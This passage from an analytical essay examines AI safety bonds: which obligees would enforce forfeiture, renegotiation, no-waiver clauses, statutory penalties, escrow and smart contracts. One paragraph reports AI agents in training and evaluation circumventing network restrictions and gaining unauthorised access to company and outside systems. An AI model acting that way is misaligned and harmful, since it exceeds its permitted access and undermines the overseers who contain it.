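Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, objected in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the same court had called their challenge premature in 2023 and was now calling it too late. The families then asked the full court to hear the case, arguing that the first part of the ruling gave companies a "mootness" loophole (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, 2026). The court refused in May 2026 (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

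Boeing's case is a paid settlement, but it is hard to say how much of the penalty the Justice Department gave up. According to the Fifth Circuit, the Department based its calculations on the largest fine it believed it could legally secure. If so, it gave up little money, and its main concession was the chance of a criminal conviction, which a jury might have refused anyway. The $1.1 billion also overstates what Boeing lost, because part of it stays in the company as spending on quality, some of which Boeing might have needed regardless. Similarly, an AI developer that settled by promising to finish its tests would be offering work it already owed.

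The families had a right to hear about the deal and comment on it, but not to refuse it. They were in much the same position as the research fund in the bond example.

A bail bond is a promise, backed by money, to obey the court's conditions. In 2019 Carlos Ghosn, the former chairman of the carmaker Nissan, was on bail in Tokyo awaiting trial on financial charges. He had deposited ¥1.5 billion (about $14 million), and one condition was that he stay in Japan. In December he escaped to Lebanon. Japanese law lets a court take all or part of the deposit after it revokes bail, and the Tokyo District Court took all of it.

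The forfeited money went to the state, so the court had as little to gain from it as the Commission had from the fines on Spain and Portugal. But the court also had almost nothing to lose by enforcing the bond. It already held the cash, nobody could dispute that Ghosn had left, and it no longer had to work with him. The court also had other defendants on bail, who would have noticed if he had got his money back. The bond still failed in its main purpose, since Ghosn left even though he stood to lose the whole ¥1.5 billion.

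## Who would hold an AI safety bond and whether they would enforce it

The Tokyo court could take Ghosn's deposit and lose almost nothing by doing so. Most of the bodies that might hold an AI developer's bond would find enforcement harder, because they buy the developer's models, own its shares or compete with it. Suppose each in turn is the obligee of the $500 million bond in June, two tests are unfinished, and the terms let the obligee keep the money.

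| Obligee | What it could gain by enforcing | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Money, standing with voters | Goodwill of a supplier, tax revenue, a national lead in AI |
| Public safety institute | Money, a name for independence | Access to the developer's next model |
| Investor | Money | Value of its shares |
| Large customer | Money, better-tested products | Favorable prices and early access |
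| Rival developer | Money, a weaker competitor | Leniency when it breaks its own promise |
| Charity or foundation | Money for its mission | Future donations |

### Governments and safety institutes

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that governments regulate AI companies they also depend on for their own operations and sometimes for investment and taxes. US national security agencies are among these companies' customers. OpenAI (2025) announced in October that it could sell these agencies access to its models on any company's cloud. A defence department that relies on a developer's models will not want a forfeiture to frighten that developer's lenders, and it can say so to the agency that holds the bond.

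A government may also want the early release. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down. If the rival launching in June were Chinese, a minister might decide that the early release justified skipping the tests.

In the bargaining model, all these concerns raise E, the obligee's cost of enforcing. A large enough share of the bond could outweigh them, but forfeited money would often go to the treasury, so the officials deciding whether to enforce would receive little of it. Their main reward would be public approval, which depends on whether the skipped tests led to harm. A breach that has hurt nobody by June is the easiest to forgive, even though the tests were meant to find dangers before anyone got hurt.

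A safety institute understands the tests better than any other candidate, but it can't do its job without the developer's help. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent employee-level access, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same. A developer that grants such access voluntarily can withdraw it, or offer more of it in return for a waiver. The institute might accept because a closer look at the next model could do more for safety than punishing the release of the last one. It would therefore be more useful certifying whether the developer ran the tests, while someone else decides what happens to the money.

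### Investors and customers

A safety bond can be small compared with an investor's stake in the company that posted it. In October 2025 Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. Suppose it also held a $500 million safety bond posted by OpenAI. Collecting the money would reduce the value of Microsoft's shares by 27% of that sum, or $135 million, and leave it $365 million better off. So owning shares does not by itself make enforcement unprofitable. But because the stake is 270 times the size of the bond, Microsoft would lose that gain if the forfeiture also alarmed other investors and reduced OpenAI's value by another 0.27%.

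An investor also shares in the profits of the breach. If the early release is worth $300 million to the developer, an investor with a 27% stake gains $81 million. It could get that by agreeing in May to drop the two slowest tests, even if the developer paid it nothing for agreeing.

Microsoft also earns money by supplying OpenAI. Its revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, with another $6 billion still owed, according to Prior (2026), *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. The whole bond would equal about eight days of that revenue. About 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue depends on OpenAI, according to an estimate in Corden (2026), *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*. However, Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, describes Microsoft building its own models and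 competing directly with OpenAI, which would make it a stricter obligee than it might have been a few years ago.

An ordinary customer, such as a bank or a hospital, has more reason to want the tests finished, because it suffers if the model fails. But it has an interest in only some of the tests. A hospital cares whether attackers could use the model to break into its network, but gains little from a test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer can also offer a customer a discount or early access to the next model in exchange for a waiver, and make it look like ordinary business.

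### Rival developers

A rival would be the least reluctant to enforce the bond. In the version of the example where the obligee keeps the money, forfeiture costs the developer a further $100 million in lost business. If the rival wins all of that business, D is 100 and E is −100, so waiver produces no joint gain for the two to bargain over. Rivals also know where to look for a breach, though they would have a motive to invent one.

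The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* first reported in September 2026 that the two developers had come close to testing each other's models. A Chinese summary of the report, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, describes the proposed agreement as legally binding. Each company would have tested only models that the other had already released, which would have been too late to support a promise about testing before release. Neither would have kept the other's data. The talks had reached the contract stage when the companies dropped the idea "for unknown reasons", according to coverage quoted in Ehsan's (2026) *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*.

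Suppose two developers each post a $500 million bond payable to the other. If only one releases early, it loses $500 million, but if both do, the two penalties cancel without anybody waiving anything. If releasing early earns each of them $100 million even when the other does the same, both gain by skipping their tests together. A ring of three developers, each holding the next one's bond, has the same flaw. Sending the forfeited money to a research fund would stop the debts from cancelling, but each developer could then waive the other's penalty in exchange for a waiver of its own.

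The two laboratories would need a way to reach an understanding, and the largest laboratories already talk to each other about safety. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported such work in September. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施* (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy said the contacts had gone on for weeks and needed no special exemption from competition law. Such talks may well do good. A secret deal to relax safety tests would be legally and morally different, but outsiders would have trouble telling it from an honest revision of the tests. Ehsan raises the related worry that two dominant laboratories certifying each other could keep smaller competitors out without improving safety much.

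### Charities and foundations

An independent charity that funds safety research would probably be the obligee least willing to waive the bond in June. It could spend the $500 million on its mission, and it doesn't need the developer's products or shares. This charity is the research fund from the original example, except that it now has the power to enforce the bond.

The trustees are less reliable in May. They could sell permission to drop two tests, just as the agency that keeps forfeited money could, and they may sincerely believe that $150 million of new research is worth more than the tests.

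A foundation tied to the developer also has an investor's problems. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit that founded OpenAI is now the OpenAI Foundation, and its commercial arm is a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission alongside profit. The Foundation owns about a quarter of the corporation, so a forfeiture that hurt the company would reduce the Foundation's wealth. But state attorneys general, who took an interest in the restructuring, might object if the Foundation did not enforce the bond after a breach for that reason.

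### The clause that OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote

No obligee has yet had to decide whether to enforce an AI safety bond, but OpenAI and Microsoft have rewritten an AI contract term that had a public purpose. For years, their agreements contained a clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The clause was not a safety bond, because nobody deposited any money, reaching AGI was not a breach, and Microsoft, the investor, stood to lose rather than OpenAI, the developer.

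Under the clause, OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences did not cover AGI (CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quotes the wording). The clause was originally meant to keep such a powerful technology out of commercial use, according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows it from 2019 onwards. The companies' 2023 agreement reportedly counted AGI as achieved only once OpenAI had systems that could earn its early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion. That test is easier to verify than the published definition of AGI, but it has little to do with how dangerous a system is.

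By 2025, OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to restructure, and Microsoft withheld it because it wanted the clause removed, as The Decoder reported, citing The Information. Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely and cut it off (see Fortune 2025).

Microsoft and OpenAI settled in October 2025. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and included models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft could pursue AGI on its own, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft supported OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI could also buy computing power elsewhere without first giving Microsoft the chance to supply it, and could offer some products on other clouds.

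In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. Under the October terms, those payments would have ended once the panel verified AGI. Willison takes the new wording to mean that the clause no longer has any effect.

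Again, each side gained. OpenAI got a cap on its payments and the right to sell all its products through any cloud company. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models and in exchange stopped paying OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

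Hart and Moore would predict this for a term that blocks a joint gain. The public, which the clause was supposed to protect, had no say in either change. How much protection the public lost is debatable, because the clause kept AGI from Microsoft but did not stop OpenAI from selling it, and an outside panel is a better judge than a board with billions of dollars at stake.

The example does show that two sides with other business together can renegotiate a commitment. Microsoft could use its veto over the restructuring to reopen the clause, and each company had plenty to offer in exchange. A developer could likewise renegotiate its safety bond as part of a much larger deal with an obligee that was also its investor or supplier.

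### Punishments that reward the punisher

Repeated dealings can also make people enforce their agreements. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, worked out when this happens, using the prisoner's dilemma and other games. In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. If two laboratories have promised each other to test their models, a laboratory cooperates by finishing its tests and defects by skipping them.

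| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

*A's payoff comes first.*

In a single round, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 0. If the game goes on indefinitely, the players also consider future payoffs, multiplying each one by a discount factor between 0 and 1 for every round they have to wait. The discount factor is low if they are impatient or doubt that there will be another round. With a discount factor of one-half, getting 2 in every round is worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on, or 4 in total.

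The usual way to sustain cooperation is to threaten to end it for good after one defection. A cheat would then get 3 once and 0 ever after, which is worse than the 4 from continued cooperation. But once somebody cheats, carrying out the threat gives both players 0 when they could return to 2 each. The victim may well suggest overlooking the offence "just this once", as Farrell and Maskin put it in a short companion paper, *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), and a player who expects this will cheat.

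The remedy is a punishment that the victim enjoys. After a defection, the offender has to cooperate for one round while the victim defects, and then both go back to cooperating. With the same discount factor of one-half:

- **The victim** gets 3 and then half of 4, a total of 5. Forgiving the offence at once would bring only 4, so it insists on the punishment.
- **The offender** gets −1 and then half of 4, a total of 1. If it refuses, it gets 0 now and faces the same punishment in the next round, which is worth only 0.5. It accepts.
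- **A player thinking of cheating** can expect 3 now and half of 1 later, or 3.5. Honesty is worth 4, so it doesn't cheat.

With discount factor δ, accepting the punishment is worth −1 + 2δ/(1 − δ) to the offender. It accepts if this is at least zero, which requires δ ≥ 1/3. The same minimum applies to deterring the first offence, and to the case where the players can threaten to defect for good and never renegotiate. In this game, the freedom to renegotiate therefore does not raise the minimum δ, provided the players choose the right punishment.

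Farrell and Maskin call an arrangement weakly renegotiation-proof if it never requires the players to follow one part of it when both would do better under another. Endless mutual defection fails this test because both players would rather go back to the start, but the one-round punishment passes because the victim would lose by going back.

A forfeiture paid to the obligee has the same advantage and does less damage than the punishment in the game. In the game, the injured laboratory is compensated by skipping its own tests, which exposes the public to a second untested model. With a bond, the offender pays money instead, so the injured laboratory can keep testing.

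A punishment that helps the victim isn't always available. Farrell and Maskin also study two firms that collude to share a monopoly's profits. If the firms compete by choosing how much to produce, the best collusive deals survive renegotiation as long as each firm gets more than a ninth of the profits. If they compete on price, each needs almost a third, because it is hard for a firm to make money while punishing a rival that can always undercut it. In a variant of rock-paper-scissors, no punishment works and the players do no better than if they had met only once. Two laboratories that can only punish each other by racing harder could be in a similar position, since racing may hurt them both.

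Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definition of renegotiation-proofness is right for more than two players, because some of the players could then make a separate deal. If five laboratories agreed to punish any laboratory that skipped a test, two of them might agree not to punish each other.

### Would there be enough breaches to build a reputation?

If an agency receives none of the forfeited money, its most likely reason to enforce the bond is the effect on later developers. Suppose enforcing still costs it $20 million, and it values each properly tested release at $5 million. It should enforce if a waiver would lead developers to skip their tests on more than four later models.

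Developers also have to believe that the agency thinks this way, and the best evidence is how it treated earlier breaches, which may be few. The catastrophe-bond proposal in AI Frontiers assumes five major laboratories. If each posted four bonds a year and broke one in twenty, the agency would face one breach a year. These rates are guesses, and bonds that worked well would be broken less often. A criminal court handles far more bail cases, so occasional leniency does little damage to its reputation for enforcement, but the AI agency's entire record could be one waiver.

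The first case would therefore matter a great deal. An agency that looked ahead would want to enforce the bond strictly, but nobody would yet know how much harm a forfeiture would do, and the developer could plausibly call the case exceptional. Splitting the bonds among several obligees would make the problem worse, because each would see only a fraction of the breaches. If one agency held them all, its decisions would at least add up to a record. Giving the agency a share of the forfeited money would also help, because developers can work out what it stands to gain but not how strict it is by disposition.

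Reputation also depends on the players expecting to deal with each other again. The threshold of 1/3 in the prisoner's dilemma includes the chance that the game continues, so if the players think there is only a 30% chance of another round, cooperation fails however patient they are. A developer that expects its next model to give it a permanent lead may likewise see little reason to keep the agency's good opinion.

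Bonds might be breached more often if they covered how developers contain their AI agents rather than tests before a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its importance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

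An outside agency would have had little chance of finding four cases among 141,000 transcripts. It would have learned of them only because Anthropic looked for them and reported them. The stricter the agency's reputation, the less a developer would want to look for such cases or report them. With $500 million at stake, Anthropic would have had a strong reason not to look.

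## No-waiver clauses, statutory penalties and automatic forfeiture

If an obligee can't be relied on to enforce a bond, one option is to take the decision away from it. The easiest way to try this is to add a clause to the bond in which the developer and the agency promise never to waive the forfeiture or change the terms.

### A clause that forbids changes

Hart and Moore assumed that such a clause is worthless because the people who signed it can cancel it, and common-law courts mostly take the same view. The classic case is *Beatty v. Guggenheim Exploration Co.*, which New York's highest court decided in 1919. An employment contract ruled out oral waivers and amendments, but the employer later consented orally to an investment by the employee. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that the clause did not defeat the consent: "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other." The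 same parties made both agreements with the same power to contract, so the later one prevails.

The rule is broader in the standard American restatement of contract law, under which the parties to a contract can't agree to give up their power to vary it. Yet Davis (2006), in *The Demand for Immutable Contracts*, found no reported case in which anyone had asked an English or American court to enforce a complete ban on changes to a two-party contract. The cases, including *Beatty*, concern bans on changes made in a particular way, usually orally. A court would probably extend the rule to a safety bond if either party sued.

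The UK Supreme Court rejected part of Cardozo's reasoning for English law in *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018). Rock rented office space in London from MWB and by February 2012 owed more than £12,000. Rock's director proposed over the phone to spread the debt across the rest of the year, and the trial judge found that MWB's credit controller had agreed. Her boss then rejected the plan, and MWB locked Rock out and sued for the money. The contract required both sides to sign any variation, but the Court of Appeal reasoned, much as Cardozo had, that by agreeing over the phone the two sides had also agreed to drop that requirement.

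The Supreme Court disagreed and held the phone agreement invalid. Lord Sumption, who gave the main judgment, noted that an international convention on sales, ratified by 89 states, allows informal contracts but still upholds clauses that require changes to be in writing. So people can, without contradiction, agree to limit how they will make later agreements. A party that leads the other to rely on an informal change can lose the protection of such a clause, but the informal promise alone isn't enough. Lord Briggs agreed with the result but thought that two parties who had the clause in mind could still drop it orally.

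Under this ruling, an official could not waive a $500 million forfeiture over the phone if the bond required signatures. Sumption notes that these clauses help companies control which employees may agree to changes, which would be useful to an agency too. A signed waiver also gives journalists and legislators a document to request. But the case was only about the form of a change. The developer and the agency can still sign an amendment that removes any term, including the signature clause. The clause also doesn't stop an agency from leaving the forfeiture uncollected without signing anything.

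### Should courts enforce a complete ban?

Jolls (1997), in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, argued that contract law should do more to help people bind themselves, because both parties can gain from being held to the original terms even if both later want to change them. For example, the worker in Fudenberg and Tirole's model has less reason to make an effort if she expects to renegotiate her pay. According to Davis, Jolls thinks the problem is common in employment, sharecropping and managers' pay.

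In Davis's example about honesty, a software company offers to build a retailer's website for $100,000 but plans to demand $150,000 in August, when the retailer will no longer have time to hire anyone else. If no court would enforce the higher price, the company would gain nothing from the low offer. Similarly, a developer that knew its bond could never change would have no reason to sign a demanding list of tests that it meant to negotiate away later. The low bidders for Latin American concessions seem to have expected that their contracts could be changed.

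One objection to banning changes is that people can't foresee every change they will need, and a clause that allows only the good ones is very hard to write. The parties can also disguise a change as a separate deal, and the party that could invoke the ban may be afraid to. Davis's retailer might let a higher price stand because it needs the software company's support staff, much as a safety institute might overlook a change because it needs access to the next model.

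A ban could also discourage developers from signing at all. According to *Designing Contract Modification*, companies that expect their bargaining position to improve will commit to a long contract sooner if they know they can reopen it. A developer in that position might refuse an unchangeable bond this year and accept a changeable one. The agency would have to decide whether a changeable bond was worth having from a developer that signed partly because it expected to weaken the terms.

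Davis is sceptical that companies want complete bans on changing their contracts, partly because a substitute seems to be available already. The companies can agree that any change will trigger a payment to a trustee acting for a very large group, such as every member of a local business association. A single outsider wouldn't work, because the companies could buy the outsider off, as in Schelling's house sale. If the software company gets its price raised by $50,000, it owes the trust the whole $50,000. The trustee may not waive the debt, the beneficiaries may not sell their interests, and ending the trust requires every beneficiary's consent. The retailer gets a share of whatever the trustee recovers and can't sign that share away, so once it has its website, it has a reason to report the change.

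If this trust were attached to a safety bond, it could stop the rewrite in May, which rules against waiving penalties don't cover. The developer would gain $300 million by getting two tests dropped but would owe the trust the same amount, so it would have nothing to share with the agency. The amount would be hard to prove, because a price increase is written in the new contract but only the developer knows what an early release is worth to it. A fixed payment would be easier to collect, though common-law courts are hostile to sums they regard as penalties. Davis believes courts would accept the trust, but there is no sign that anyone has used one this way.

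Canadian lawyers already use a similar device when a company raises money by selling its loans or other assets to a trust. They often name all the members of an organisation, such as a local United Way charity, as beneficiaries, so that nobody can gather enough consents to wind the trust up early. Davis infers that if many companies wanted unchangeable contracts, their lawyers would have adapted this device by now. That inference is reasonable for companies but much weaker for safety bonds, which are meant to protect people outside the contract who don't instruct the lawyers.

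Davis also thinks the law should consider how a ban affects outsiders, and worries that companies would use unchangeable contracts to keep competitors out of a market. On this test, a safety bond is a better candidate for enforcement than most contracts, because outsiders are the ones who lose when the parties rewrite it.

### A penalty that officials must impose

Unlike the parties, a legislature can create a term that the parties have no legal power to cancel. How much this achieves depends on whether the law requires officials to impose a penalty or only allows them to.

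Since 2000, California's regional water boards have had to fine a polluter at least $3,000 for each serious violation of a wastewater permit. A violation is serious if the discharge exceeds its limit by 40%, or by 20% for more toxic substances. Repeated smaller violations lead to the same fine. A board can impose far more, up to $10,000 a day plus a charge for each gallon of a large spill. But it can't go below the minimum just because it sympathises with the polluter or wants to avoid an argument.

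The rule applies to very simple facts. The polluter measures its own discharge and must report the results, so a violation usually appears as a reported figure above the limit. Whether a developer finished a named test before release is a similarly simple fact.

The boards still have some room for leniency. If a board has approved a timetable for repairs in advance, the violations it covers can be exempt from the minimum fines as long as the polluter keeps to the timetable. This resembles the rewrite in May. A board can also let a small town spend its fine on repairing its own sewage works. Other polluters can put part of a fine into an environmental project, up to $15,000 plus half of anything above that, so a polluter that owes $100,000 could direct $57,500 to a project. The polluter still spends the money, but it may get something it wants in return.

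A board can also fail to issue a mandatory fine. By 2008, so many violations had gone unfined that the state water board began a campaign to clear the backlog. The law had taken away the boards' power to forgive a violation, but someone still had to issue each fine.

Inaction like this could defeat a mandatory forfeiture too. Suppose a law required the agency to collect at least $350 million of the $500 million bond after any breach. An early release is worth $300 million to the developer, so a developer that expected the agency to act would finish its tests. If it thought there was a one-in-five chance that the agency would do nothing, its expected loss would fall to $280 million, and it would release early. Raising the minimum to $400 million would raise the expected loss to $320 million.

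### A penalty that an official may seek

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, leaves enforcement to the judgement of the state's Attorney General. In July 2025, while the law was still a bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) described a civil penalty of an unspecified amount, which only the Attorney General could seek in court. The final law kept that restriction and set a maximum of $1 million per violation, with no minimum.

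A large developer violates the law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. This gives legal force to promises that were previously voluntary. If a framework commits the developer to finishing a set of tests before release, skipping some of them could lead to a lawsuit. But only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, and may choose to settle or decline to sue. The developer can also avoid a violation by changing the framework first, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

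In the running example, though, the small size of the penalty is a bigger weakness than the official's discretion. The developer gains $300 million by releasing early, so even a mandatory $1 million fine would not deter it unless a court counted the release as hundreds of separate violations or the bad publicity cost far more than the fine.

The committee also wanted outside auditors to check each year, from 2030, whether developers were following their own safety protocols, but the final law left this out. Such audits would have made it harder to say that there were no grounds for a lawsuit, though they would not have obliged the Attorney General to bring one.

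### The legislature can change its mind

Neither the developer nor the agency can change a penalty fixed by statute, but the legislature can amend the statute. Under the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, the main duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and the EU's legislators have since postponed the duties to December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

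Nobody waived a fine, because the duties had not yet begun. This makes the postponement closer to the rewrite in May than to a waiver in June. It also had a respectable reason, since the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were late. The delay did not cover the separate duties on general-purpose models, which include the leading developers' large language models. Those duties began in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power, but not the obligation, to fine the models' developers.

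Amending a law takes months of public debate and the votes of people who may have no dealings with the company. A developer with a rival launching in June could hardly have obtained a change in time. A statute therefore protects well against one developer's request for special treatment. It protects much less when every developer wants the same relief, or when a government decides that its whole industry is falling behind. Developers would also be most tempted to skip their tests under those conditions.

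### Escrow and the direction of the default

Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall to a level fixed in advance. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that because the level is set in calm conditions, nobody has to decide during a panic. A bond could work the same way if a breach triggered forfeiture automatically.

An ordinary escrow still lets the developer and the agency agree to waive the forfeiture. A bank or law firm holds the money for two parties and typically releases it when both sign an instruction or a court orders it to. If the developer and the agency jointly tell the bank to return the $500 million, the bank has no reason to ask whether the developer finished its tests. The research fund, which would have received the money, doesn't sign the instruction and may not hear about it.

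The parties can improve on this by choosing what happens if nobody acts. In the example, the bank waits for the agency's instructions, so the agency in effect waives the penalty by doing nothing. The escrow agreement could instead require the bank to pay the research fund 30 days after the model's release, unless an independent tester has certified that the developer finished every test before the release. The developer would then forfeit the money by default, and a waiver would require a signed document.

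The agency that may not accept payment waived the penalty to save the $20 million cost of enforcement. With this small change, the bank pays out by default, so the agency no longer has to spend that money unless the developer sues and it has to defend the payment. Without that cost to save, it gains nothing from either forfeiture or a waiver. However, an agency that may sell waivers can still sign the joint instruction in exchange for $250 million.

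### Code that nobody can instruct

Holden and Malani (2019), in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?*, try to remove the joint instruction as well. They begin with an imaginary machine into which a company puts a large amount of cash. The machine burns the cash if the company breaks its promise or if anyone, including a court, tries to switch it off.

They then suggest building something similar with a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (a shared ledger copied across many computers). The company places digital money under the program's control when it signs. If the program detects a breach, it transfers the money, and no bank, agency or judge has a key that would stop it. A court could not reverse the payment either, because that would take a majority of the computing power behind the ledger or, on some ledgers, a majority of the currency.

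A court could still order one party to compensate the other for the penalty. Holden and Malani answer that the program can raise the penalty to offset the compensation. If the penalty is $100 and a court awards the company $30, the program raises the penalty to $130. This works only if the program controls enough money to cover the increase, so a $500 million bond might need a considerably larger deposit.

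The program also needs a way to detect a breach. It can read the ledger, and Holden and Malani would give it access to the parties' bank accounts and messages, but none of these would show whether a test for biological weapons risk was complete. A person or organisation has to report that, and whoever does so acquires much of the power that the agency has lost. A tester who wanted to spare the developer could certify a half-finished test. But the tester would have to make a false statement, which is riskier than the leniency an agency can offer openly, and an auditor could later check the statement against the test records.

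Holden and Malani acknowledge that a program will enforce an honest mistake. In their example, a company accidentally emails a draft offer, and the program treats it as final. It would be much more serious if a program wrongly took $500 million. They also accept that a government could ban such contracts, though they think this unlikely because blockchains have other uses that powerful companies would defend. Both had worked as consultants to a blockchain start-up when they wrote the paper, so they may have been inclined to optimism.

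### The ledger that its users rewrote

In 2016 the users of the Ethereum blockchain reversed a transfer that a smart contract had allowed. The contract ran an investment fund called The DAO, which had raised roughly $150 million. In June an attacker exploited a flaw in the code and moved about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, into a separate account. The ether was worth around $50 million and made up more than 4% of all ether in existence. The fund's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing it for several weeks.

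In July most of the network switched to new software that moved the ether to an account from which the investors could reclaim it. Some users objected that the code had been the agreement and that nobody should overrule it. They kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic, where the original transfer still stands.

Holden and Malani are right that a court could not have carried out this reversal alone. It happened because most of the people who ran the network wanted it. Their reasons were unusually strong, since many had invested in The DAO and a thief holding so much ether threatened the rest. An AI developer that had forfeited a bond could expect far less sympathy, and $500 million is a much smaller share of Ethereum today. A private blockchain run by a few companies would be easier to rewrite, especially if the developer was a large customer of theirs.

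### Handing the money back

Whoever receives the payment can return it, even if no one can stop it from being made. Holden and Malani describe how two companies could comply fully with a contract and sign a second one that undoes its effect. Apple, for example, could pay a glass supplier the agreed price for one order and get part of it back through a lower price on the next.

With a safety bond, the program might pay $500 million to a government agency in July. In September, another department might buy software from the developer for $450 million more than it was worth. The ledger would show a complete forfeiture, but the developer would have lost only $50 million. A developer that foresaw this in May would release the model early.

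Holden and Malani suggest programming the contract to impose a penalty if the two parties make any second deal. They admit that this would also block legitimate business. A government that already buys AI services from the developer could hardly accept this term, and the program would also have to detect payments made through other departments or subsidiaries.

The recipient's incentives still matter after forfeiture. If the agency keeps the money and values it, it has no reason to hand back $450 million. If the money goes to the treasury, the ministers who arrange the refund don't personally pay for it, and they may want to keep the developer financially healthy.

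Under the original bond, the developer and the agency could settle without the research fund's consent. After an automatic transfer, the fund owns the $500 million. The developer would lose money by offering more than that to get it back, so no deal can leave both with more cash. This works only if the fund is independent, because a charity that expected large donations from the developer might still find a way to return the money.

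The parties could avoid the problem of the recipient by destroying the money, as the imaginary machine does. Holden and Malani also suggest sending it to randomly generated accounts and publishing the keys, so that anyone can take it. This seems unwise when the bond is an AI developer's, because the developer would know roughly when the keys were coming and has some of the world's best programmers, so it might well take the money back. Destruction is more reliable, but a government could still rescue the developer with other money.

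### Leaving the bond behind

A developer may also escape a penalty by restructuring or relocating. If only the parent company signed the bond, it could transfer the finished model to a subsidiary and let the subsidiary release it in June. The parent itself would not have released anything, so the bond has to cover releases by affiliates and by anyone who acquires the model. SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue toward the threshold for large developers, which makes it harder to escape the stricter duties by splitting the company.

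James Hardie, an Australian company that once made asbestos products, combined a restructuring with a waiver. In 2001 it moved its parent company to the Netherlands and left its former asbestos subsidiaries with a foundation that was meant to pay victims. The old Australian parent had a right to call on the new Dutch one for up to A$1.9 billion, and the court was told of this right before it approved the restructuring. The group cancelled the right in 2003. An inquiry in 2004 found that the foundation was short by more than A$1.5 billion, and after a public outcry the company agreed to pay into a new fund.

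The right to call for the money failed as a safeguard because the company that owed the money could influence the company entitled to it, and no outsider had to agree to the cancellation. A cash deposit at an independent bank would have been much safer, since it would have stayed there even if the parent company moved abroad.

A deposit provides less leverage over future models. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, which was still being negotiated, and within days he said it had no plans to leave. Such a threat can influence legislators even if the company would rather stay. A developer that moved abroad after depositing $500 million would still lose the money if it released the model with two tests unfinished, provided the bond covered releases from anywhere. But it could develop its next model in a country that didn't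 require a bond.

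## Third-party beneficiaries and dispersed claim holders

In the original bond, the research fund has no say when the developer and the agency bargain over the $500 million it was due to receive. A different bond could give the fund a legal right to the money. The fund would then be a third-party beneficiary, meaning someone outside a contract who can enforce a promise in it. That right protects the penalty only if the developer and the agency can't cancel it as easily as they can cancel the bond's other terms.

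### When two parties lose the power to change their contract

American courts long disagreed about when the parties to a contract lose the power to cancel a promise that benefits an outsider. Williston, in *The Law Of Contracts*, compared cancelling a promise made solely for an outsider's benefit to taking back a gift. If the outsider already has a right, it shouldn't disappear without the outsider's consent, so the answer depends on when the right begins. In Illinois it began immediately until 1997, when the state's Supreme Court decided in *Olson v. Etheridge* that this rule restricted the freedom to contract too much, according to a summary by Casebriefs. The court adopted section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of the common law that many American courts follow.

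Under section 311, the developer and the agency can still change or cancel the promise by agreement, unless the bond itself rules this out. Without such a term, they lose the power as soon as the fund does one of three things before hearing of the change:

- It materially changes its position because it justifiably relied on the promise.
- It sues to enforce the promise.
- It assents to the promise after the developer or the agency asks it to.

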